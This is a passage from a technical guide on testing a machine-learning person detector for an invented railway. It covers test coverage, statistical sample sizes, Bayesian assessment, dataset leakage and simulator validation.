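Earlier experiments give the idea some support. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on images selected to cover combinations of two, three and four labels. These selections did not reproduce the developer's quality figures, and those covering combinations of more labels differed more from the mix in the training data. In a second experiment, they tested a classifier of pedestrians' attributes with a reported accuracy of about 95.5%. Selecting combinations uniformly gave a clearly different figure. Selecting them according to how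 often each label occurred came closer, and modelling the dependencies between labels came closer still. But the test images came from the training data, so the experiment shows how to reproduce the developer's figure without showing whether it would hold on a street.

This argument counts against quoting an average from a combinatorial test, but only weakly against running the test. Cases drawn by frequency would include very few people lying in snow at night, where the invented system might be most dangerous. Testers can sometimes correct a combinatorial result by weighting each class by its frequency, as Wiesbrock suggests, but they need results from every class that occurs in practice. The nine tests leave 72 of the 81 combinations untested, so the railway needs one set of cases for finding failures and another for estimating the miss rate.

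### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests exercise. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate* (2023) gives the usual definition for combinations, which is the proportion of valid combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. "Valid" excludes impossible cases, such as snowfall inside a tunnel. The nine invented tests cover 100% of pairs, 33% of three-way combinations and 11% of four-way combinations, so a coverage figure means little unless the size of the combinations is also given.

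*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a variant called set-difference coverage, the proportion of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. Suppose the invented supplier's training images contain every combination of the four factors except those with snow. Nine of the 54 pairs in the railway's tests involve snow, so 17% of the tested pairs are missing from the training data. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, testers should consider the difference between test and training data, and this measure quantifies it, though the manual sets no threshold. Both coverage measures depend on how the planner chose the factors and levels. Dropping posture from the list would leave the three-way coverage of the same nine tests at 33%, now 9 of 27 combinations instead of 36 of 108, and the figure would not show that the list no longer included people lying down.

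Other measures use the model's internal activity. Programmers commonly measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but this is almost useless for a neural network, since nearly any input runs all of the code. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a set threshold in at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage in every network it examined, but never more than 34% neuron coverage. Researchers hoped that tests activating more neurons would also uncover more faults.

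The evidence for that hope is weak. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured how well neuron coverage and several refinements correlated with the number of faults that different test subsets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-guided searches were less effective at uncovering defects than searches guided by the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in input alters the output. They also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had uncovered, so the two approaches may find different faults.

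*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), however, reports a significant positive correlation, in all the models it examined, between failed tests and coverage of "critical pathways" through the network. This measure counts only pathways that the analysis has already identified as critical, so it is much narrower than a count of all active neurons.

Some newer measures do not behave like coverage, because adding tests can lower the score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a 2023 measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, its variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Counting only tests that raise the score makes the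 result depend on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in their experiments. They also argue that coverage and fault detection are different goals, since a set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults but leave normal use untested.

That argument supports using coverage to describe a test set, but it is not a reason for an acceptance authority to rely on neuron coverage. Developers may find neuron coverage useful for generating new tests. The invented railway needs to know whether anyone tested the system with people lying in snow at night, and it cannot learn that from the percentage of active neurons.

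### Factors nobody listed

All of these methods start from a list of factors, and planners may be unable to write an adequate one. Suppose safety rules at the invented test track require every dummy to wear an orange vest. The railway runs its nine tests, covers every pair and sees no failures. If the detector relies on orange, it could still miss most people in dark coats, and neither these tests nor more combinations of the same four factors would reveal the problem. The Department of Defense warns that testing becomes harder when a programme has not identified all the relevant conditions early.

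Randomising and recording test conditions partly protects against factors nobody listed, but testers can do this only for conditions they notice. If the testers had varied the clothing at random and recorded it, failures would have clustered among the dark coats, even though clothing was not a listed factor.

Testers usually respond to this objection by searching for the missing factors. In exploratory testing, they change conditions as they go and follow up anything odd, such as an alarm that comes slightly late. In adversarial testing, people or programs look for inputs that make the system fail. The Department of Defense's methods for improving coverage include experimentation, automated searches for outliers, and automatic variation of simulated environments. The department suggests that simulations running faster than real time could examine trillions of scenarios.

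These searches can find failures that planners would not think to test for. If the alarm stays silent when a tester wears a dark coat, the team can add clothing to the next plan as a fifth factor. But each kind of search also misses some failures. A simulator that does not model glare from wet rails cannot reveal a failure caused by glare, however many scenarios it runs. Attacks that alter individual pixels find inputs that fool the detector but that a real camera may never produce. Kim and colleagues warn that testing only with such inputs can leave a model exposed to failures on difficult but ordinary cases that no attack would generate.

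Recordings from ordinary train journeys also help, because they contain unlisted factors in roughly the proportions in which they occur. For example, some people in the footage will be carrying umbrellas even if nobody thought to list umbrellas as a factor. Cases drawn from Wiesbrock's model contain only what its authors put in. However, even months of recordings may not include rare factors, and encounters with people on the track are themselves rare.

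The objection therefore means that planners can't claim a test plan is complete, but the reply gives them a reasonable way to improve it. A search that finds nothing new is evidence only about the places where people looked. Suppose the invented railway's testers find five new factors in the first week, two in the second and none in the third. The list may be nearly complete, or the team may have run out of ideas. Bringing in a second team that has not seen the list would help show which is true. The railway should record who searched, for how long, with what tools and under which conditions, so that the acceptance authority can judge how much weight to give a lack of new findings.

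## How many tests support a statistical claim

The invented railway's acceptance claim is a rate of at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. Before the trials begin, the railway must decide how many encounters to stage to estimate that rate, separately from its search for failures.

### The bound from a run without misses

Call the true miss rate p. A single encounter passes without a miss with probability 1 − p, so n independent encounters all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad system can get through a short trial by luck. The planner chooses n to make such luck rare, usually no more than 5%:

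(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the railway needs 2,995 encounters without a miss. For any small p, the required number is close to 3/p.

Engineers report such a result as 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher miss rate would pass the trial less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit, given what was known before the trial.

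The trial is hard on good systems. One that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 encounters without a miss. Even at 1 in 10,000 the chance is 74%. The planner can allow one miss and run a longer trial, adding the probability of exactly one miss to the formula:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 4,742 encounters, and the system that misses 1 in 10,000 now passes 92% of the time. Allowing two misses takes 6,294 encounters, so the earlier hypothetical result of 2 misses in 2,998 would prove little. The observed rate was 0.67 misses per 1,000 encounters, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.1 per 1,000.

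A similar formula works for failures per hour or per mile. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take it from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles when no component has failed. Their example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. To pass, it must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without a false braking, where A is the acceptable rate of false braking and α is the accepted chance of passing a bad system. The railway's invented limit on false alarms was 1 in 50 hours of driving, so the railway needs 150 hours of driving without a false alarm, or about 237 hours with one.

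The railway must choose the number of permitted misses in advance. Betschinske and colleagues note that testers may not simply extend a failed test of this kind, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. Suppose the railway plans for 2,995 encounters, sees one miss and carries on to 4,742. A system with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would now pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential designs let testers look at results along the way, with stopping rules set beforehand to allow for the extra looks.

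### When the number holds

The encounters have to be independent. If the invented railway stages 300 situations ten times each, and the system does the same thing every time it meets the same situation, the 3,000 runs contain only 300 separate pieces of information. They support a limit of about 1 in 100. (Consecutive video frames raise the same problem, which the next section takes up.)

The system must also stay unchanged during testing. If the supplier adjusts the alarm threshold after 2,000 encounters, the count restarts at zero unless someone can show that the earlier results still apply.

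The trial also needs a reliable test oracle. Suppose its timing equipment records one late alarm in four as punctual. To hold real misses to 1 per 1,000, the railway would have to hold recorded misses to 0.75 per 1,000, which takes 3,993 encounters to demonstrate. The railway can make this correction only if it knows how often the oracle errs.

Finally, the encounters have to follow the operational profile. Encounters on ordinary journeys would do so automatically, but at the roughly 200 a year assumed earlier, collecting enough would take 15 years. The railway therefore has to stage encounters, drawing the light, weather, distance and posture for each at random in the proportions expected in service. Even if snow is scarce during the trial, the railway must not replace snowy encounters with dry ones.

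The last of the four conditions is probably the hardest to meet, because the railway must know the profile before it can sample from it. The railway cannot detect an error in the profile from the results.

### Rare conditions inside an average

If 1% of the invented railway's encounters happen on foggy nights, about 30 of the 2,995 will. If the system misses nobody in those 30, the same formula with n = 30 shows only that its miss rate on foggy nights is below about 9.5%. As in the earlier example of people lying on the track, a system could miss 9% of people on foggy nights and still meet the acceptance claim if it missed nobody else.

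Showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 on foggy nights takes 2,995 foggy encounters. With random sampling, the railway would have to stage about 300,000 encounters to get that many. Deliberately staging extra foggy encounters would cost far less, but it changes how the results must be combined.

One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, argued that "risk hot-spots" matter for public acceptance regardless of the net failure rate. The contributor also objected to comparing a vehicle's record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones. A railway could make the same mistake by testing a system in clear weather and comparing the result with drivers' year-round performance.

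### Tests chosen for coverage

Coverage tests do not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in the operational profile. Suppose the invented railway takes all 81 combinations behind its earlier nine-test table, runs each 37 times and records no misses. It has 2,997 successes, which would be enough if they came from a random sample. But suppose 40% of real encounters involve one combination, a person standing 400 metres away on a dry day, and the system misses 1 in 100 of them. The system would still pass all 37 tests of that combination 69% of the time. In service, that fault alone would cause 4 misses per 1,000 encounters, four times the limit. A random sample of the same size would include about 1,200 encounters of this kind, and the chance of no misses among them is less than 1 in 100,000.

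Weighting each class of encounter by its frequency, as described earlier, can still turn such results into a rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. It requires a result for every class and a credible estimate of that class's share of encounters. The tests within each class must also follow the profile, or their results must be corrected for departing from it.

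Two classes are enough to show the benefit for the invented railway. It stages 4,020 encounters in ordinary conditions and 400 on foggy nights, with no misses. At 97.5% confidence for each class, the miss rate is below 0.92 per 1,000 in ordinary conditions and below 9.2 per 1,000 on foggy nights. Weighting these limits by 99% and 1% gives an overall limit of 1 per 1,000. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. Betschinske and colleagues also add chances of error this way when they combine separate estimates. With 1,425 more encounters than the simple trial, the railway has cut the limit for foggy nights from 9.5% to 0.92%. If fog is three times as common as the railway thought, however, the overall limit rises to about 1.17 per 1,000.

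Developers of automated vehicles have largely moved from accumulating miles to scenario-based testing, in which they stage or simulate situations likely to cause trouble. Zhao and colleagues accept that this saves effort but say that developers cannot yet use it to determine when to stop testing or how much risk remains. Testing every scenario on a list does not give the probability of a crash.

They also dispute that scenario-based testing is always better at making a vehicle safer. In their model, the vehicle has a single fault, which the developer removes as soon as a test exposes it. If a fraction q of operational scenarios triggers the fault, the probability that t random tests all miss it is (1 − q)^t. Dividing the scenarios into classes and testing each class equally changes how many tests reach the fault. With the railway's 81 combinations, each gets 1.2% of the tests. A fault confined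 to a combination that makes up 0.1% of encounters would receive twelve times as many tests as under random sampling, while a fault confined to the combination that makes up 40% would receive about one thirty-second as many.

The faults that deliberate searches uncover may also matter little in service. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing hundreds of such faults would barely change the failure rate. This argument is about the average failure rate, though, and the railway may still want to remove a rare fault that affects only people lying on the track.

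Simulation adds another gap between the tests and the claim. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring it by comparing failure rates in real and simulated scenarios. In their illustrative example, 500 real scenarios produce 17 near misses (3.4%) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but they calculate 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, and only an improved simulator raises it above 95%.

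The method needs failures to compare. With a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the invented railway would have no misses in 500 real encounters about 61% of the time. In that case, a simulator that could never produce a miss would match the real results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with rare failures and say that trust in a simulator also needs evidence about its physical models and how it was built.

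### Failure rates too low to test

The number of tests grows in proportion as the permitted failure rate falls. Kalra and Paddock worked out the consequences for self-driving cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States, with 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives:

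n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to do it without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Any significant change to the software during those years would put in doubt whether the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

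Aviation requirements are stricter still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

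Butler and Finelli considered whether testers could instead extrapolate from the faults they find and fix. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. Projecting that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Early faults are easy to find because they cause frequent failures. Later faults cause fewer failures, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves the system less.

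They allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 16 days. The invented warning system might qualify, since encounters are rare and a simulator can produce thousands in a day, but the claim would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different route. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. It therefore has only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first see the system run that long without failing.

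The same formula applies roughly to encounters. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the invented railway would have a 91% chance of another 300 without a miss, but only a 50% chance of another 2,995.

Other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and nobody had a prior opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore give only about 92%. Having separate teams build several versions of a program improves reliability, but far less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are difficult for every version. For example, a second camera model might fail to detect the same dark coat against the same dark embankment.

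Neither paper shows that such systems are unsafe, and Littlewood and Strigini note that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over long use. That reliability is hard to establish before they enter service. The arguments also leave room for more modest claims. Tests on a track could support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, though not 1 in a billion. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defence research laboratory, maintained that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, although unlikely to be practical in all of them.

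More recently, Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce the amount of testing required, including redundancy, virtual driving and scenario-based testing. One of the more straightforward is to separate a fault from its consequences. If only one unjustified braking in ten could lead to a collision, the acceptable rate of unjustified braking is ten times the limit on collisions, and the required test distance falls by a factor of ten. They concluded that every approach had shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective, but the conclusion deserves some weight because the car-parts supplier Continental, which would gain from shorter tests, funded the work.

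### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation for 2,995 encounters does not use anything the railway knew before the trial. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates it with the test results. Hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, however. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior, then finds the least favourable answer consistent with them.

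Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use two main kinds of statement. The first gives the assessor's confidence that the system meets an engineering target stricter than the limit to be demonstrated. Independent tests, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems could support that confidence. The second sets a lower bound on the failure rate, because even the best comparable detectors make some errors.

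Suppose the invented railway's assessor is 90% confident, before the trial, that the system misses at most 1 person in 10,000. The worst-case prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the rate within the target that makes a run without misses least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, the unacceptable rate that makes such a run most likely. Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence after a clean run. With prior confidence a, target t and limit b, the confidence after n encounters without a miss is:

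a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives 830 encounters instead of 2,995. Unlike a classical confidence level, the 95% is now the probability that the system meets the limit. That probability depends heavily on the assessor's prior.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Encounters without a miss needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
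| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs more encounters than the classical formula requires, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

The method can also be much more demanding than an ordinary Bayesian calculation. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered assessors who assign a probability to each range of failure rates without specifying how it is spread within the range. They proved that the worst case can be found by placing each range's probability at a single point, which reduces an unmanageable search over all distributions to a search for the positions of a few points.

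They then compared the results with those from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They tested three claims about future operation, the strictest of which was a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands correctly. Under the uniform prior, each claim needed 4,602 demands without failure. When the assessor stated only what that prior implied about three ranges of failure rates, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands. The lower figure had depended mostly on the detailed shape of the uniform prior, which no evidence supported.

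A single failure can greatly increase the number of tests needed. For the assessor who was 90% confident, with a floor of 1 miss in a million, one miss raises the requirement from 830 encounters to about 7,660, well above the classical 4,742. With a floor of 1 in a billion, the requirement is about 14,560, and with no floor, no number of successes is enough. The worst-case assessor reasons that a good system would be practically perfect and would never have missed anyone, so the miss shows that the system is bad. Nothing in the stated evidence contradicts this argument, though it sounds unreasonable.

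The 2026 paper shows that missing details about failures are dangerous under the same reasoning. It is about a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. Some records show only that the monitor failed, not how. This does not affect the number of tests needed unless a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who does not know its type may calculate that fairly few further successes would restore confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who knows the type needs about a thousand times as many, and with weaker prior knowledge can never regain confidence.

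Ignoring the type of failure therefore makes the result too optimistic, even in a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad correct for this by repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the two types and keeping the lowest confidence. The invented railway can avoid the problem by recording misses and false alarms separately from the start.

Doubt about whether test outcomes are independent also weakens the result. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for the possibility that successive outcomes are related, confidence rose with the first successes and then fell, eventually to zero, because a very long run without failure starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions. For the railway, a thousand encounters without a failure in one mild week could be weaker evidence than a few hundred spread over a year.

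### Whose prior?

One objection is that the result now depends partly on the assessor's opinion. A supplier that wants a short trial has a strong incentive to claim 90% confidence, and the table shows how much that claim would shorten the trial. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledge that the partial prior will strongly influence the answer for very reliable systems.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* who had helped rework Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way replied that ignoring prior knowledge is less realistic. The many precautions developers take while building a vehicle give some grounds for confidence before it drives, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to what people could already claim. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to elicit expert judgement and calculating whether the conclusion changes under other defensible values.

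The reply is sound, but justifying the prior can take more work than the tests it saves. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a supplier relying only on its record would need all eight of eight earlier systems to have succeeded to justify 90% confidence in the next one. Success means a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that with the classical formula would take 29,956 encounters without a miss for just one earlier system. Other evidence could support the 90% figure, but the acceptance trials can't, because their results enter the calculation separately.

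The railway can avoid choosing a prior for the acceptance authority by calculating how much confidence before testing would be enough to reach 95% confidence afterwards. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, anyone who was at least 89% confident beforehand that the system met the stricter target can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. After 2,000, a starting confidence of 76% is enough. The authority can then decide whether the development records justify that much confidence or whether it wants more encounters.

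## Tests on reserved data and in simulation

Staging thousands of encounters on a track takes months. Stored images and simulators can supply as many cases in an afternoon, so the invented railway will want to use both. But either can make a system look better than it is. The developer may already have used the test images during development, and a simulator may leave out whatever makes real cases hard.

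### The four datasets

DoD Manual 5000.101 divides a programme's data into four classes.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting the settings that control learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring the capabilities and limits of the finished model | Developers and testers |
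| Independent test | Evaluating performance in operation | Testers and a trusted agent, but not developers |

A model can memorise its training examples, and the Department of Defense does not allow programmes to evaluate operational performance on them. Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and test data may too, so all three can have the same gaps, like the lack of snow in the invented supplier's images. Developers and testers share the test dataset so that they evaluate the model consistently. If the supplier reports a recall of 97% on the shared test images and the railway measures 93%, they are probably using different versions or scoring rules.

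Testers reserve the independent test dataset for independent evaluation only and withhold it from the developer. It must share no instances with the other datasets. It must also represent operational conditions, contain both familiar and new kinds of example, and allow for faulty inputs, such as images from a dirty lens. The programme manager and the test organisations set up a trusted agent to help build, maintain and withhold the data.

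Withholding the data is useful even when the supplier is honest. A supplier that knows the reserved images include people with umbrellas will naturally collect more training images of umbrellas. The test score then improves more than performance on the line, where people also carry ladders and push bicycles.

The railway should keep extra unfamiliar cases separate from the representative images and report a score for each set, because mixing them in would mean the images no longer matched the proportions seen in ordinary service.

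Testers also have to decide what to tell the supplier about failures. As Wiesbrock points out, developers cannot fix a misclassification like an ordinary bug, and usually retrain the model on more examples of the same kind. If the railway hands over the reserved images that the detector failed on, the supplier can train on them, and they are no longer reserved. The railway could instead describe the failure, for example "people lying in snow", and keep the images. According to the manual, the independent dataset is expected to grow over time, which helps replace images that testers have had to disclose.

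Finally, the test has to use the model that will run on the train. Developers often shrink, or compress, a model to fit a vehicle's computer. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, mentioned storing the model's numbers less precisely, removing parts of it, and training a smaller model to imitate it. They then tested again in simulation. The manual also tells evaluators to consider the effects of compression. The railway should therefore run its reserved images through the unit that goes in the cab, because a score from the supplier's workstation may be for a different model.

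### How scores become inflated

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during development. With video, this can happen by accident. If the invented supplier shuffles all its frames and sets aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test frame will have a neighbour in the training data, taken a moment earlier and showing the same person in the same coat. If the detector finds 99% of people in frames like these and 90% of people who don't appear in the training data, the shuffled test will give a recall close to 99%. Recall on the real line will be 90%, because everyone there will be new to the detector. Even if only 30% of the test frames have such neighbours, the test will give a recall of 92.7%.

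The manual's ban on shared instances does not clearly prevent this, since two neighbouring frames are different images. The railway needs a stricter rule that all frames from one train run stay in the same dataset. Keeping all frames from a line or season in one dataset would be stricter still, and would bring the test closer to what the acceptance authority wants to know.

Wrong labels can inflate a score when the labellers and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the reserved images, but the labellers overlook 50 who are hard to see. The detector finds 940 of the 950 labelled people and 10 of the 50 unlabelled people. Its measured recall is 940 / 950, or 98.9%, but its true recall is 950 / 1,000, or 95%. The 10 unlabelled people it found count as false alarms. Random labelling mistakes, by contrast, usually lower a good model's score. The railway can estimate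 how much labelling errors distort the score by staging some of the images itself, so that it knows where every person is.

Reusing a test set to choose between versions of a system inflates the score of the version chosen. Suppose the invented supplier trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 95%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 independent images of people. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will typically score a little over 96%. If the supplier submits that version and quotes that score, the excess over 95% is due to luck, and the version would score about 95% on a fresh set of images.

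The same thing happens with reserved data if the railway returns a score for every version the supplier submits. The supplier never sees an image, but it learns which changes raise the score. Limiting the number of submissions and returning only a pass or fail slow this down. Replacing some of the images between submissions also helps, but makes scores harder to compare. The shared test dataset is better for comparing versions.

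### Correlated frames

A large number of images can contain little information. Suppose the invented railway tests its detector on 10,000 frames, 200 from each of 50 train runs. Frames from one run, like the repeated encounters discussed earlier, are not independent, and the detector tends to succeed or fail on many of them together.

Score each frame 1 if the detector finds the person and 0 if it doesn't, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. If any two frames from the same run have a correlation of ρ, the sum of the scores from a run of m frames has this variance:

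mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the frames were independent, the variance would be mσ². Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a factor called the design effect. With 200 frames per run and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 frames provide about as much information as 10,000 / 20.9 ≈ 480 independent frames.

If the measured recall is 90%, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 2.7 points. A run without any misses is also weaker evidence, because the upper bound on the miss rate rises from about 1 in 3,300 to roughly 1 in 160.

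Longer recordings barely help, as these figures for the same correlation show.

| Train runs | Frames per run | Total frames | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 478 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 498 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 3,448 |

Fifty runs can't provide more information than 50 / 0.1 = 500 independent frames, however long the recordings are. The railway should spend its money on more runs, preferably on different days and lines, because runs made in the same week may also resemble one another.

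The railway can estimate the correlation from how widely the runs' scores vary. With a recall of 90% and independent frames, the 50 runs' scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to nearly 10. If the detector gets every frame right, the scores do not vary, and the railway has to take a value for the correlation from earlier tests. The formula also assumes that all pairs of frames in a run are equally correlated, although neighbouring frames are usually more alike than distant ones. A simpler remedy is to count each encounter as one result, which is also the unit in the acceptance claim.

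### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

A system may do well on reserved data from familiar places but fail when the surroundings change. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with a small driverless car that had to keep to its lane and avoid obstacles. They trained a neural network to steer from camera images, using nearly 180,000 samples based on 50 laps in one laboratory room. In that room, the car completed all 10 of its real test runs. They then moved it to a larger room with a different floor colour, a busier background, narrower lane markings and no centre line. It left the track in all 3 runs, after completing 37% of the course on average.

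If the room had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 286 chance that all three failures among the 13 runs happened in the new room. But the three runs there used one room and one layout, so they show that the system can fail in a new place, but not how often. The experiment also changed several things at once, so the cause is uncertain. A second driving system, which detected obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor, completed all 3 runs in the new room. The railway could learn more by changing one condition at a time, for example by filming the same dummies on the same track before and after snowfall.

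An attacker may also change the conditions. Live-fire testing assesses how well a system survives attack, and the manual requires it to include evasion and data poisoning. Evasion means deceiving the system in use, perhaps by wearing a pattern that stops the detector from recognising a person. Data poisoning means manipulating data used for training, validation or testing. Reserved images are test data, so they need protection from tampering as well as disclosure.

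A planner can measure evasion by showing the detector the same scenes with and without the manipulation. If the invented detector finds 950 of 1,000 people in the original images and 700 in the altered ones, recall falls by 25 percentage points. That loss depends on how much the attackers knew about the model and how many attempts they made, so the report should include both. The railway also shouldn't average attacks into the miss rate as it might with bad weather, because someone who finds a pattern that works can use it every time.

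### Verifying, validating and accrediting a simulator

Stored images also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had braked earlier, because the train's movement determines every later image. A simulator can recalculate the scene as the train slows. It can also repeat a rare situation exactly, run many copies at once and include collisions without hurting anyone. Its results are useful only as far as the simulated track, weather, camera and train behave like the real ones.

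Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that any difference between a simulator and reality can mislead testers. If the simulator is easier than reality, the system passes tests that it would fail on the road, which gives testers false confidence. A simulator that is harder or distorted produces false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that do not exist.

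An organisation has to verify, validate and accredit a simulator before relying on it. DoD (2024) defines the three steps in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*.

- Verification establishes whether the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications. If the specification for the invented railway's simulator says that fog halves contrast at 200 metres, someone checks that it does.
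- Validation establishes how accurately the simulator represents the real world for its intended use. Here someone compares simulated fog with images from real foggy nights.
- Accreditation is the official certification that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. The railway might accredit it for testing the detector in fog but not in snow.

A simulator can pass verification and still be wrong, since the specification itself may describe fog badly.

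Manual 5000.102 (DoD, 2024) adds rules for operational testing. The operational test organisation accredits the simulator against criteria it sets at the start, including how much uncertainty in the results is acceptable. Live and simulated tests must have matching conditions and cover as much of the operating range as possible. Programmes must also quantify the uncertainty in the results. Running more simulations reduces random error but not a constant error in the model, such as a simulated camera whose images are always slightly too sharp.

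The same manual forbids programmes to validate a simulator with data that they used to build or fit it. Reusing data in this way is a form of leakage. The manual also encourages teams to predict a result, test it live and refine the simulator, so teams that refine a simulator with live results need new data to validate it. Once the railway has used 100 real encounters to adjust its simulated camera, it needs different ones to show that the adjustment worked.

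Synthetic images in a reserved dataset raise the same problem. The AI manual permits them, but if the supplier and the railway use the same image generator, the detector may have learned the generator's quirks. The railway should at least report the scores for synthetic and real images separately. If recall is 99% on 800 synthetic images of people and 90% on 200 real ones, the combined figure of 97.2% hides the 90% on real images, which is the result that matters most.

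### Pairing simulated with physical tests

A planner can estimate the gap by running the same encounters in simulation and on the track, with the same version of the system and the same pass criterion. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the full table of passes and failures in their survey of research on the gap. The table below does this for 200 invented encounters, which the railway chose because they were difficult.

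| | Alarm in time on the track | Miss on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time in simulation | 180 | 8 |
| Miss in simulation | 4 | 8 |

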